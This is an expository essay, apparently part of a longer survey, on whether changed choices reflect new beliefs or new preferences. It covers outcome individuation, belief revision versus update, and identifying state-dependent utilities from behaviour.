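According to Baccelli and Mongin, the philosopher John Broome holds that we should distinguish two outcomes exactly when some difference between them would justify a rational person in preferring one to the other. This rule lets us distinguish wet walks from dry ones, but presumably not a walk that starts at 2.01 from one that starts at 2.02 just to explain why somebody wants the first and refuses the second.

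The principle's implications for changes of taste are less clear. It is rational to prefer mustard one enjoys to mustard one doesn't, so we may treat "brand A, enjoyed" and "brand A, no longer enjoyed" as different outcomes, and the eater's ranking of them need not have changed. But suppose a man gives up bacon because he has come to care about pigs. If we add "while I care about pigs" to his outcomes, we describe someone who wants his meals to match his values, but he now wants the pigs to live.

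Baccelli and Mongin also find the word "rational" ambiguous. Calling the guest's choice of cake rational could mean that it makes sense given that she wants to be polite, or that politeness is itself the right aim. The philosopher James Dreier objects that the guest may not have been thinking about politeness and might simply have been inconsistent. A rule that lets us supply a good reason for her would then hide her mistake.

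A rival principle drawn from Dreier's work treats two outcomes as different only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the principles, though hard to apply. We can ask a guest whether she minds taking the largest slice. It is much less useful to ask a gambler whether she distinguishes getting nothing and regretting it from getting nothing without regret, because that distinction comes from the theorist. When there is no practical way to find out what the agent thinks, Baccelli and Mongin would fall back on Broome's principle.

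Broome's principle also requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about. That is awkward for moderate Humeans, who think rationality requires an agent's preferences to fit together but otherwise lets her want anything. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends them by arguing that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. If so, we need a separate theory of whether the description is legitimate.

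### What redescription explains

Baccelli and Mongin's own main complaint is that a redescription can protect a principle without explaining anything. In the Allais case, this is usually Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a result that two acts share in some states should not affect which act the agent prefers. Once we add regret to one of the outcomes, the principle no longer applies to the two choices, so nobody can violate it by making them. But the principle also gives us no reason to expect those choices. Similarly, we can write the day into the mustard eater's outcomes to make his behaviour consistent with a fixed ranking, but this doesn't explain why he went off brand A on Friday.

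They also object that people who add regret in one place usually forget to add it elsewhere. Both of Allais's choices can be pictured as drawing one of a hundred numbered balls. In each, the bolder option pays 500 million on balls 1 to 10 and nothing on ball 11, while the cautious option pays 100 million on all eleven. On the other balls, the two options pay the same. Someone who takes the bolder option will therefore regret it on ball 11, and someone who takes the cautious one will regret it on balls 1 to 10. The amounts of regret are the same in both choices, so a person who wants to keep her greatest possible regret small will be bold both times or cautious both times, contrary to what Allais suggested.

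Disappointment explains Allais's choices better. A disappointed person compares what she got with what the same option might have paid, and Baccelli and Mongin show that a simple model of this comparison can produce both choices. However, the model violates the sure-thing principle, which redescribing the outcomes was supposed to preserve.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, prefer to keep outcomes as sums of money and include feelings such as regret in how the agent evaluates them. They think it would be "utterly unpractical" to build a theory of regret on outcomes such as "nothing, with regret". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would be inclined instead to keep detailed outcomes and the simple rule of maximising expected utility, and to put limits on the utility function, though he allows that the other approach may be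 more convenient for some purposes.

Alice's formula is an example of such a limit. Her outcomes include the money she has left, but we have specified how quality and money combine, so we can predict that she will switch at about $258,000, and we would be wrong if she didn't. If her utility could be any function of the flat and the money, we could fit it to whatever she did.

### Sunny walks in the rain

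Savage's construction causes another problem for anyone who includes the state in the outcome. His agent must have preferences among all functions from states to outcomes, a requirement known as the Rectangular Field Assumption. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains.

If the outcomes are just "walk" and "staying in", and it may be dry or rainy, there are four such functions. The woman can go out whatever the weather, stay in whatever the weather, go out only if it's dry, or go out only if it rains. She can do any of these. If we split "walk" into "sunny walk" and "wet walk", there are nine functions, but she can still do only four things. The other five are impossible because each gives her a sunny walk in the rain or a wet walk in dry weather.

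We can't just delete those five. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* explains that, to assign utilities, Savage needs a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that produces that outcome in every state. One such act would give the woman a sunny walk even if it rained. Savage's reply to Aumann, that the husband's outcomes should include whether the operation has succeeded, therefore fits badly with Savage's own theory.

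One response is to show that the theory needs fewer constant acts. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call the assumption highly problematic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credits them with a proof that two distinct constant acts are enough for essentially the same result. The woman already has one, since she can stay in whether or not it rains, and going to the cinema could be the other. But this helps only if some outcomes are described without the weather. If we also split staying in and going to the cinema into rainy and dry versions, nothing she can do has the same outcome in both states.

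Another response is to use Jeffrey's framework, where the agent ranks propositions. She can rank "I walk and it rains" without considering a sunny walk in the rain. But Mongin and Baccelli point out that in the standard version, different combinations of probabilities and desirabilities can represent the same preferences, so we can't fully separate what the agent believes from what she wants. That is a serious drawback if we want to know which of the two has changed. We can remove it by assuming that desirability has no upper or lower limit, which they find artificial. We can also start with the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, in addition to her preferences, but then her preferences alone no longer determine her probabilities.

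### Choosing a description

A modeler could describe Alice's outcomes in at least four ways, each with its own advantages and costs.

| What counts as an outcome | What changes when she wins | What the modeler gains | What the modeler loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flat | Her ranking of the flats | A short list of outcomes that can occur in any state | Any way to tell new wealth from a new taste |
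| The flat, with her wealth as the state | Which of her rankings applies | Predictions at different levels of wealth, without impossible acts | A single ranking of the flats, which Savage's axioms require |
| The flat and the money left | Only which outcomes she can reach | One ranking for every level of wealth | Savage's free pairing of outcomes with states, since she can't have $10 million left unless she wins |
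| The flat, the money left and her tastes | Only which outcomes she can reach | One ranking that covers changes of taste as well | Predictions, unless there is also a theory of how her tastes develop |

The best choice depends on what the modeler wants to know. An estate agent deciding which flat to show Alice this week needs only her current ranking of the flats. A bank that wants to know what she would buy if her savings fell has to include her money, either in the state or in the outcome. A friend who wonders whether the lottery has changed her should also include the money, but leave her tastes out of the description. If the description includes her tastes, her ranking will be the same whatever has happened to her.

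## Whether a changed world differs from new information

If the woman thinks in statements that include a time, such as "it rains at 3 pm", then when she sees the rain she learns something about an afternoon whose facts don't change, much as the diner learned that the fish was old.

Logicians usually keep the two cases apart, and *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) still assigns cases like the rain to update and cases like the fish to revision. But if they differ only because the time is left out, cases like the rain don't need a separate theory of belief change. A defender of the fixed-ranking view could then use the theory of revision, which is much more complete, for both the walk and the sushi.

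### Static worlds and static propositions

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, the computer scientists Friedman and Halpern call the contrast between static and changing worlds "somewhat misleading". They argue that revision needs propositions to be static but allows the world to change. "The block is on the table" tacitly refers to the present, so it can become false when somebody moves the block, but specifying the time, as in "At time 0 the block is on the table", makes the proposition static.

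In Friedman and Halpern's framework, an agent considers whole histories of the world, called runs, and finds some more plausible than others. When she observes something, she drops the runs that don't fit it and keeps the rest in the same order of plausibility. This is conditioning without numerical probabilities. To add times to a model that lacks them, Friedman and Halpern replace each proposition p with "p is true at time 0", "p is true at time 1" and so on. The agent's beliefs about the present stay the same, and she now has beliefs about the past and future too.

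Friedman and Halpern prove that if her undated beliefs change by update, her dated beliefs change almost exactly as the AGM theory of revision requires. One difference is that AGM revision requires her to be able to compare any two histories for plausibility, and update doesn't. The other is that standard revision lets her take in any sentence at any time, but she can't observe at noon that it rains at three. They consider neither difference serious, since some versions of revision allow incomparable histories, and they can add the missing observations without affecting what she believes after the ones she can make.

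If we specify the time of the walk, the woman has two preferences rather than one that reverses. At noon she wants to be out at noon because it is dry, and at three she wants to be indoors at three because it is raining. She can still think at three that noon was a good time for a walk. Only her belief about the weather at three has changed, and if she had known at noon that it would rain, she would already have preferred to be indoors at three.

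### The two rooms at two times

Once dates are included, conditioning is enough for both cases in Bonanno's two-room example, which seemed to need conditioning for the snapshot and imaging for the robot. Suppose the agent thinks at noon that the lights are equally likely to be both on or both off, and that the robot has a 10% chance of entering room B by one o'clock in either case. She then has four possible histories to consider.

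| Lights at noon | Robot enters B | Lights at one | At the start | After the snapshot | After she sees the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | no | both on | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Both on | yes | both on | 0.05 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both off | no | both off | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Both off | yes | only B on | 0.05 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the camera case, she knows that nobody has gone in and sees that B's light is on at one, which leaves only the first history. In the robot case, she sees the robot go in, which leaves the second and fourth. So the snapshot makes her certain that A's light is on, while seeing the robot leaves her probability at one half.

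The results differ because her evidence differs. In the undated version she accepted the sentence "the light in room B is on" both times, but she had learned more than that sentence states. Friedman and Halpern point out that revision and update both assume that an observation gives no information beyond the fact that it is true. This is rarely the case. A trekker in Nepal who sees on television that it is raining in Boston may also learn that Nepal has cable television.

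Dating also covers a case that neither operation handled. Suppose the agent gets the snapshot but doesn't know whether the robot has entered. She rules out only the third history, so the probability that A's light is on is 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91. Switching it off gains 4 if it is on, and the trip loses 3 either way, so the expected value of going is about 4 × 0.91 − 3 = 0.64, and she should go. More generally, if r is her initial probability that the robot enters, the probability that A's light is on is 1/(1 + r), so the trip is worth making if r is below one third.

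This works only if she gave the robot's entry some probability beforehand. She also needs probabilities for many histories. If each hour of a day is either wet or dry, there are more than 16 million possible days. Friedman and Halpern mention the usual remedy, which is to assume that the chance of a change depends only on the present state. She can then work out the probability of any day from three numbers: the chance that it is raining at the start, the chance that a wet hour follows a dry one, and the chance that a dry hour follows a wet one.

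In the most straightforward way of representing update with histories, a person must also believe that surprising events happen as late as possible, which can lead to odd conclusions about when things happened. In another of Friedman and Halpern's examples, a woman parks her car with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but a moment later she notices that the tank isn't full. Her husband may have borrowed the car while she was inside, but she must conclude that the fuel has only just disappeared. She might then call a garage instead of asking her husband whether he used the car.

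### Making one operation imitate the other

Even without dates, revision and update are closely related. Peppas, Nayak and colleagues (1996) proved in *Revision vs. Update* that for any consistent set of starting beliefs and any AGM method of revision, there is one update operator that gives the same new beliefs as the revision for every new sentence. Bonanno restates this result and supports it with a different argument.

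Bonanno traces this to two conditions on revision that update satisfies only in a weaker form. Under the first, an agent keeps all her beliefs when she accepts something she hadn't ruled out. The second is the counterpart for accepting two sentences together. Strengthening both conditions in the stronger version of update gives revision, so Bonanno's models of revision are a special case of his models of that version of update.

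But the result covers only one set of starting beliefs at a time. If an update operator imitates the snapshot by treating "both on" as nearest to "both off", an agent who is initially certain that both lights are off and then sees the robot go into room B would wrongly conclude that the light in room A had come on as well.

"Nearest" also means something different in each operation. According to Lang, in *Belief Update Revisited*, Peppas and colleagues argued that nearness in update depends on how the world works, so that one state is near another if the world can easily pass from one to the other. In revision, nearness depends on what the agent finds plausible, which only the agent could tell us, whereas an electrician could tell us about nearness in update. The mathematics shows that the two operations can have the same form, but it doesn't show that the same facts determine their results.

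### Supposing and learning

Bonanno goes further and questions whether either theory is about new information. In his models, an agent believes G after revising or updating by F if she already believes that if F is (or were) true, then G is (or would be) true. He therefore suggests reading both theories as accounts of what she believes on the supposition that F.

Supposing and learning can lead to different beliefs. In Bonanno's example, a man thinks his colleague Louis is too shy for parties and so didn't go to yesterday's. If he supposes that Louis did go, he thinks Louis would have been miserable and left early. But if he learns that Louis really went, he might conclude that Louis is less shy than he had thought. Bonanno also cites an experiment in which people's confidence in one event changed less when they supposed that another had happened than when they learned that it had.

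These differences can reverse preferences. Say the party is tonight, and the colleague could drive over to keep Louis company. If the colleague supposes that Louis is there, he would rather go, because Louis must be miserable. If a friend phones to say that Louis is there, the colleague may decide that Louis is enjoying himself and prefer to stay at home. His ranking of the outcomes is the same in both cases, since he would rather rescue Louis if Louis needs it and otherwise stay at home.

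The wording of a supposition can matter too. Bonanno compares his first condition on revision to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's principle for "if it is" sentences, that we should stay within the possibilities still open if we can. Update is more closely tied to "if it were" sentences. Suppose the curtains are shut, and the woman is 90% confident that the forecaster is right and it will be dry all day. Otherwise, she thinks, he is wrong and it will be wet all day. She has planned a picnic for this evening. If it is raining now, the forecaster is wrong and the evening will be wet, so she would rather cancel. If it were to rain now, the smallest change to a dry day would be a passing shower, and the evening would probably still be dry, so she would rather keep the picnic.

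On Bonanno's reading, she holds both of these preferences before she knows the weather, and her preference when she sees rain may differ from both. This makes no difference for the walk, because she cares only about whether she gets wet. But if someone says she would keep the picnic if it rained and then cancels it, she has not necessarily changed how she ranks the outcomes. She may have supposed that the rain would be a passing shower and then learned that the forecaster was wrong.

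Bonanno shows only that we can read both theories as accounts of supposition. Louis's colleague could also learn by AGM revision. When he revises, he will stop believing that Louis is shy if he finds an outgoing Louis more plausible than a shy Louis who goes to parties. The postulates don't determine which he finds more plausible, or whether he is supposing or learning.

### Changes without feedback

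Lang agrees with Friedman and Halpern that revision can handle a changing world if the propositions have dates, but he thinks update still has a narrower use. He argues that the new sentence in an update describes the effect of an action, not something the agent has observed. Updating by F means working out what the world will be like after someone makes F true, without feedback about the result.

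Katsuno and Mendelzon's observer was in this position. She knew only that her robot had followed its instruction about the book, so she was right to remain unsure about the magazine. Lang describes a case with the same form in which update gives the wrong answer. Someone knows that either Bob or his colleague is in the office, but not both, and then sees Bob walk out. She should conclude that the office is empty, but if she updates by "Bob is out", she keeps the possibility that the colleague was there alone, so she still doesn't know whether anyone is in.

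The difference is that she saw Bob leave, so she knows he had been inside. If the first observer had watched the robot pick up the book, she would likewise have known the magazine was already on the floor. An agent who only updates can't learn about the past from what she sees now, because update never drops a starting possibility.

In Lang's other example, Bob runs the mathematics laboratory on Monday and a colleague runs the computer science laboratory. On Tuesday we hear that one of them resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now runs mathematics. Since heads of laboratories usually stay long, we should conclude that Bob resigned and his colleague didn't. We reach this conclusion by revising our beliefs about who held each post on each day. If we update instead, we no longer know who runs computer science, because we treat Wednesday's news like an order to put Charles in charge of mathematics,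 whoever was running it before.

So Lang distinguishes revision from update by the information the agent receives, not by whether the world has changed. If the woman knew that a storm would start at three and sat behind closed curtains with an accurate clock, she could use update alone to conclude at three that it was raining, without seeing any rain.

### Why someone who sees rain does both

Usually, though, people also observe the world after it changes. Lang recommends first projecting what the change will do and then revising using the feedback. *Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) had already combined these steps. In its model, an agent explains what she observes by a starting condition, an event and the outcome of that event. She gives each of the three a degree of implausibility, where 0 means unsurprising, and adds them up. She then believes whatever follows from the explanations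 with the lowest total.

In one of his examples, a woman thinks she left her book on the patio, though it might be inside, so the patio has an implausibility of 0 and the house has 1. Nothing happening has an implausibility of 0, rain has 1, and somebody turning on the sprinkler has 2. Rain would soak a book on the patio, but the sprinkler would wet only the grass. The outcome of each event is certain, so it adds no implausibility.

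| Book | Event | Total | Grass | Book afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the patio | nothing | 0 | dry | dry |
| On the patio | rain | 1 | wet | wet |
| On the patio | sprinkler | 2 | wet | dry |
| Inside | nothing | 1 | dry | dry |
| Inside | rain | 2 | wet | dry |
| Inside | sprinkler | 3 | wet | dry |

If she sees that the grass is wet, the best explanation is that it rained on the patio, so she thinks her book is ruined. If she also hears that the book is dry, two explanations tie with an implausibility of 2, and she no longer knows where she left it. If the sprinkler had an implausibility of 3, she would conclude that the book had been inside all along. She would then have corrected her belief about the book's location because the weather changed, even though the location hadn't.

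Boutilier proves that this method gives the same beliefs as updating an agent's whole plausibility ranking for the events that might have happened, then revising it by what she observes. The method becomes ordinary revision if the only possible event is that nothing happens, and ordinary update if the agent treats every starting condition as either fully plausible or impossible.

This also partly represents the woman's wish for sunshine, which update alone could not do. Boutilier's updated ranking includes both dry and rainy worlds, because it might not have rained. If she then revises by a method that preserves the order of the dry worlds, she can compare the most plausible dry worlds with the most plausible rainy ones. But Boutilier leaves open which methods of repeated revision would work here.

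There is a probabilistic version, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, call filtering. Let b(s) be the agent's old probability for state s, p(s′ | s) the chance that s has turned into s′, and p(o | s′) the chance of observing o in s′. Her new probability for s′ is proportional to

p(o | s′) × Σ p(s′ | s) b(s).

The sum accounts for the change in the world, and the factor in front of it accounts for the observation. Suppose the woman knows that it was dry at noon and thinks there is a 10% chance that rain has started by three. At three, she sees drops on the window. The probability of seeing them is 0.9 if it is raining and 0.05 if it is dry, since the neighbour sometimes waters his garden. The two products are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for rain and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for dry weather, so the probability of rain is now two thirds. A walk is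 worth one third of 2, or about 0.67, less than the 1 she gets from staying in.

If she had only projected, she would still think there was a 10% chance of rain and would go out. If she took the drops into account but assumed that the weather couldn't have changed since noon, she would give rain a probability of zero and have to attribute the drops to the neighbour's hose. She would go out in that case too.

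She could get the same two thirds by listing the histories "dry, then rain" and "dry, then dry" and conditioning on the drops. Friedman and Halpern's approach and Lang's therefore imply that she should believe the same thing. When the facts are dated, she needs only one operation, but she still has to know what the world was like before and how it tends to change.

### What dates leave out

Suppose the woman knows that it will rain from three to four and be dry for the rest of the day. She wakes from a nap behind closed curtains and doesn't know whether it is half past two or half past three. She knows she would like to be out at half past two and in at half past three, but she can't tell whether to put on her shoes. When the radio gives the time as half past three, she decides to stay in, although she has learned nothing new about when it rains.

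Dated propositions can't express what the radio told her. "It is now half past three" changes from false to true, and dating it leaves only the triviality that at half past three it is half past three. Friedman and Halpern's framework can represent this belief because it evaluates beliefs at "points", each a history paired with a time, and an agent may be unable to tell two points apart. The woman can assign probabilities to points and shift those probabilities to later points as time passes. This shift is a small piece of update that dating propositions doesn't remove, but it doesn't require a new ranking or a separate model of preference.

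Other preferences depend on how soon something will happen. Someone has to clean the gutters on either Friday or Saturday. All week she prefers Friday, but when Friday comes she prefers Saturday, though she has learned nothing about the gutters or the weather. If the outcomes are "gutters on Friday" and "gutters on Saturday", her ranking of them has reversed, and new information about the world can't explain why. As with other reversals, we can represent this by adding the time of her choice to the state or to the outcome, so it doesn't need a separate model.

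Sometimes the agent never discovers a change. If the husband who borrowed the car had filled the tank before bringing it back, his wife's preferences would have stayed the same, like those of the woman who hadn't noticed the rain. This case doesn't need its own model either. If a neighbour later tells her about the drive, she can condition on that like any other fact about the past.

No theory of belief change, with or without dates, can explain an unnoticed change of taste. Suppose something happens on Tuesday that puts the mustard eater off brand A, but he doesn't realise it. On Wednesday he buys another jar because he believes he will enjoy it, and at dinner he finds that he doesn't. His beliefs explain why he bought the mustard, but not why he dislikes it. We can add "he dislikes brand A from Tuesday on" to the history, and he can learn this at dinner, but he disliked the mustard before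 he learned it. To explain the dislike, we need a model of how events affect tastes.

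## Whether behaviour can show what has changed

The mustard eater discovers at dinner that he no longer likes brand A, but his grocer sees only that he has stopped buying it. For all the grocer knows, his customer may dislike the taste, believe that the recipe has changed or have less to spend on mustard. Economists have traditionally tried to answer such questions from people's choices alone, an approach they call revealed preference. But if an outcome's value to someone can depend on the state of the world, even a complete record of that person's ordinary choices may not separate their beliefs from their values.

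Suppose a woman bets small sums on tomorrow's weather, and each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. She is indifferent between winning $1 if it is dry and winning $4 if it rains. Two descriptions of her fit this indifference equally well.

| | Probability of dry weather | Probability of rain | Worth of a dollar if dry | Worth of a dollar if it rains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
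| Unequal values | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

On both descriptions, a bet that pays *a* dollars if it is dry and *b* dollars if it rains is worth 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* to her, so both predict the same choice between any two bets on the weather. Her choices fix only the products, 0.8 and 0.2, and we can split each product into a probability and a value in many ways.

In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) gives a general method for replacing a person's probability p(s) for a state s with another probability q(s), which is to multiply her utility in that state by p(s)/q(s). This works for any q that gives every possible state a positive probability, and the new description fits Savage's axioms whenever the old one did. So an economist who concludes from her bets that she thinks dry weather is 80% likely has assumed, without observing it, that a dollar is worth the same to her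 in either weather.

If she simply dislikes rain, this doesn't affect the probabilities we infer from her behaviour. Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that we can add a fixed amount to someone's utility in one state without changing those probabilities. But we can infer the wrong probabilities if the weather affects how much an extra dollar is worth to her.

The same problem arises when her choices change. Suppose by Friday she would give up $1 in dry weather for only $2 in the rain. She may have raised her probability of rain from 0.2 to one third, with a dollar still worth the same to her in any weather. Or she may still think rain is 20% likely, while a dollar has become worth twice as much to her when it rains. In that case, we can't tell from her bets whether she now needs taxis on wet days or has come to enjoy shopping in the rain.

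This distinction does not matter for predicting more bets of the same kind, but it does once her probabilities change for a known reason. Suppose a trusted forecaster convinced her that the chance of rain was exactly one half. She would accept $1 in the rain in place of $1 in dry weather if the two were worth the same to her, but would want $2 if a dollar were worth 1.2 to her in dry weather and 0.6 in the rain. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, analyse a contract whose designer misjudges in this way the probabilities and values of the person it is meant to motivate. The incentives can then lead that person to act against the designer's best interest.

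### Asking people what they think

One remedy is to ask the woman how likely she thinks rain is, but she may not act on the answer she gives when no money depends on it, so economists often pay for accuracy. One popular method, the quadratic scoring rule, pays a fixed sum minus an amount that grows with the square of the error. If money is worth the same to her in any weather and she is neutral towards risk, she does best to state the probability she believes.

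Tsakas shows that this fails when money is worth more in one state than in another. Suppose the woman believes dry weather has a probability of two thirds, and values a dollar at 1.2 if it is dry and 0.6 if it rains. A deduction then hurts her twice as much on a dry day, so she protects herself by overstating the chance of dry weather. Her best answer is 0.8, the same number we would have wrongly inferred from her bets.

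Researchers run into this problem when they study things people care about. Tsakas mentions work that combines women's stated chances of getting pregnant with their choices of birth control to estimate how they value the possible outcomes. Women have a stake in whether they get pregnant, so the usual methods may measure their beliefs inaccurately, and any error carries over into the estimated values.

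Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a way to find people's probabilities and utilities without assuming that they rank outcomes the same way in every state. In the version that Baccelli explains, the researcher asks for hypothetical preferences as well as real ones. For example, suppose Mr Smith would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died, and he thinks her operation has an even chance of success. In his real bets, he values a dollar he would win if she lives twice as much as a dollar he would win if she dies. Someone who assumed that he valued money equally in both cases would conclude that he thought she had a two-thirds chance of living.

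The researcher now asks him about lotteries that specify her chances of survival, so his own opinion of the operation's chances no longer affects his choices. One lottery offers even chances of "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed". Another offers even chances of "$0 and the operation has succeeded" and "$200 and the operation has failed". He is indifferent between them, so $100 is worth as much to him if she lives as $200 is if she dies. Dividing the two-to-one ratio in his real bets by this two-to-one ratio in values shows that he thinks success and failure are equally likely.

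The answers can also show why someone ignores money in a particular state. Suppose Mr Smith's real bets suggest that he doesn't care what he wins if his wife dies. If he does care about money in the hypothetical lotteries where she has died, he must think her death impossible. If he doesn't care about money in those lotteries either, we can't infer anything from his bets about how likely he thinks her death is.

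However, the full method requires comparisons that nobody could face as choices. Mr Smith has to say whether he prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed", although his wife is certainly alive in one and certainly dead in the other. A system that Karni and Schmeidler developed with Karl Vind avoids this by supplying only one set of chances. But according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the choice of those chances is arbitrary, so that system doesn't guarantee a unique answer, while Karni and Schmeidler's own does. The researcher also has to assume that Mr Smith's hypothetical preferences match his real preferences about money within each state, and that he can predict how he would feel.

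### Adding more choices

Drèze's remedy needs no impossible comparisons, but it works only for people who can influence which state occurs, like his archer. To see why influence helps, suppose a runner's chance of staying healthy this winter is 0.8 if she trains and 0.5 if she rests. She doesn't mind whether she trains or rests, and money is worth the same to her whether she is healthy or ill. She will then train if a bet pays her more for staying healthy, and rest if it pays more for falling ill.

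To redescribe her with values of 1.2 in health and 0.6 in illness, we have to divide her probabilities by those numbers. When she trains, 0.8 and 0.2 become 2/3 and 1/3, as they did for the woman betting on the weather. But when she rests, 0.5 and 0.5 become 5/12 and 5/6, which add up to 1.25, so they can't be probabilities. The only values that work in both cases are equal ones.

Drèze and Aldo Rustichini showed that choices fully identify the set of probabilities an agent can bring about if that set is varied enough. Otherwise they identify it only in part, and the researcher may have to return to hypothetical preferences. Baccelli's 2019 result makes the requirement more exact. He assumes that the agent finds no way of influencing the state more burdensome than another, and that how a state affects the value of money to her doesn't depend on which bet she has taken. Under these assumptions,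 it is enough for her choices to involve as many independent probability distributions as there are states, meaning that none of them can be obtained by combining the others. Neither the walker nor Mr Smith meets this requirement, since she can't influence the weather and he can't influence the operation.

Baccelli adds that influence isn't always necessary. Suppose the woman thinks the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5, and judges each bet by the probability that makes it look worst. She uses 0.5 for rain when a bet pays more in dry weather and 0.2 when it pays more in the rain. These are the runner's two distributions, so the same redescription fails. But her range of probabilities may reflect caution as well as belief. And if she maximises expected utility with a single probability, as most of the theory assumes, we still can't infer that probability from her bets.

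Tsakas's own remedy uses ordinary bets and adds a second uncertain fact, which he calls a proxy. In his example, a man is completely paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered. He is also in a trial that gives him an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo, and which one he receives is the proxy. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she won't care which he was given.

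We can therefore offer her a bet on the drug that counts only if he recovers. Her husband is then well whether she wins or loses, so a dollar has the same value to her either way. Suppose such bets show that she gives the drug a probability of 0.8 if he recovers, and similar bets show that she gives it 0.4 if he stays paralysed. Her overall probability for the drug is 0.5. Since 0.5 is a quarter of the way from 0.4 to 0.8, she must give recovery a probability of 0.25, and we can then fill in the whole table.

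| | He recovers | He stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A placebo shouldn't affect his chances of recovery, so she originally gave him the same chance as she gives him if he takes the placebo, which is 0.05/0.50, or 10%.

The method depends on assumptions that her bets can't confirm. If the drug had unpleasant side effects, she would care whether he had taken it even after learning how he was. If she thought a placebo could help him, the last step would be wrong. Tsakas replies that there are many proxies to choose from, and that we need only one that makes the assumptions believable. For example, we could use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery, as long as she doesn't know whether her husband has it.

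To find out what an event has changed, we could measure her belief in this way before and after it. If her belief stayed at 10% while her insurance choices changed, we would know that the value she places on money in one state relative to the other had changed. We still wouldn't know whether her circumstances or her tastes had caused that change.

Other remedies need data that are even harder to get. A method Karni proposed in 1999 assumes that utility has an upper and a lower limit in each state. Its estimates approach the person's true beliefs as the stakes grow without limit, so a researcher would have to pay out enormous sums or ask about imaginary ones. Jay Lu's 2019 method requires many choices made after independent signals. It suits a bank that approves thousands of loans, but not a wife whose choices depend on whether her husband recovers from a single illness.

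### What repeated choices can rule out

Most of these remedies try to separate beliefs about the world from values. But a person can also be unsure of her own tastes, and learning about them can look like acquiring new ones. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, show how an observer can use choices over time to tell the two apart. The observer sees how often people choose each option, but not the preferences behind their choices.

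In one model of learning, the agent has a fixed taste that she doesn't fully know, and she values an option at its expected worth given what she has learned so far. Her estimate may rise or fall, but she can't expect it to do either on average, because if she did, she should already have changed it. Probability theorists call this the martingale property.

Suppose soup is worth 5 to a woman, and she thinks ice cream is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3, so she expects it to be worth 6. In June, she has to order one lunch for July and one for January. By January she will know how much she likes ice cream. The expected worth of ordering ice cream for both months is 6 + 6 = 12, and that of ordering ice cream and then soup is 6 + 5 = 11. She might well want soup by January, so she would rather leave the second order until then, but if she has to commit in June, she won't order soup for January.

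Suppose someone prefers ice cream every July and soup every January. In June she orders ice cream for July and soup for January, although she could have ordered the same dish for both months. Frick and colleagues prove that someone who is learning about a fixed taste never does this, except perhaps when two options tie. Conversely, they prove that if someone plans ahead sensibly, always ranks some pair of prizes the same way and never makes such a choice, we can describe her as learning about a fixed taste.

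The order for ice cream and then soup therefore rules out learning about a fixed taste for the two dishes, which the test can separate from every other explanation. She could still have a fixed ranking of combinations of dish and month. The test also doesn't show whether cold weather makes soup more useful to her or her tastes change with the seasons.

If people can't order in advance, we can look for a weaker sign of learning. At least some of those who chose ice cream when soup was available must choose it again when they later face just those two dishes, because learners can't all expect to have been wrong. The later choice must be between two options, because someone who doesn't know whether she prefers mild or hot curry might sensibly start with medium. Once she finds out, she'll never pick medium from all three, but she'll still choose it over mild if she turns out to like hot curry.

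Neither condition is easy to check. A single diner who orders ice cream and then soup breaks the rule for advance orders, but she may have ticked the wrong box. For repeat choices, the theory requires only that some people choose ice cream again, however few. If none of 100 diners do, the true share of people who would could still be as high as about 3%.

An earlier choice can also predict a later one without having influenced it. Frick and colleagues expect someone who voted Republican in 2016 to be more likely than a Democratic voter to vote Republican in 2020, because political preferences tend to last. Suppose half of all mustard shoppers prefer brand A and half prefer brand B. Each month, 40% of them keep their old preference and the rest draw a new one at random. Of the people who buy brand A this month, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% will buy it again next month, while only 30% of those who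 buy brand B this month will buy brand A next month. Eating brand A has no effect on preferences in this example, but a grocer who saw these figures might think it had given people a taste for it.

Another of Frick and colleagues' conditions helps to detect a real effect. Suppose a restaurant offers fish or soup to 100 diners, and 60 choose fish. It offers fish, soup or curry to a similar group of 100, and again 60 choose fish, so the curry attracted only people who would otherwise have had soup. The 60 fish eaters in each group should therefore have the same mix of preferences. A week later, everyone chooses between fish and soup. If 45 of the first 60 choose fish again but only 30 of the second 60 do, and the gap is too large to be chance, then seeing curry on the menu has changed the diners in some way. It may have changed their beliefs, for example by suggesting that the cook is good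 with spices, or it may have changed their tastes.

Their main model assumes that preferences change independently of what people consume. This excludes habits, such as the smoker's, and tasting something to find out about it. They say their results extend to such cases if the observer also records what each person actually consumed.

### How illness changes the value of money

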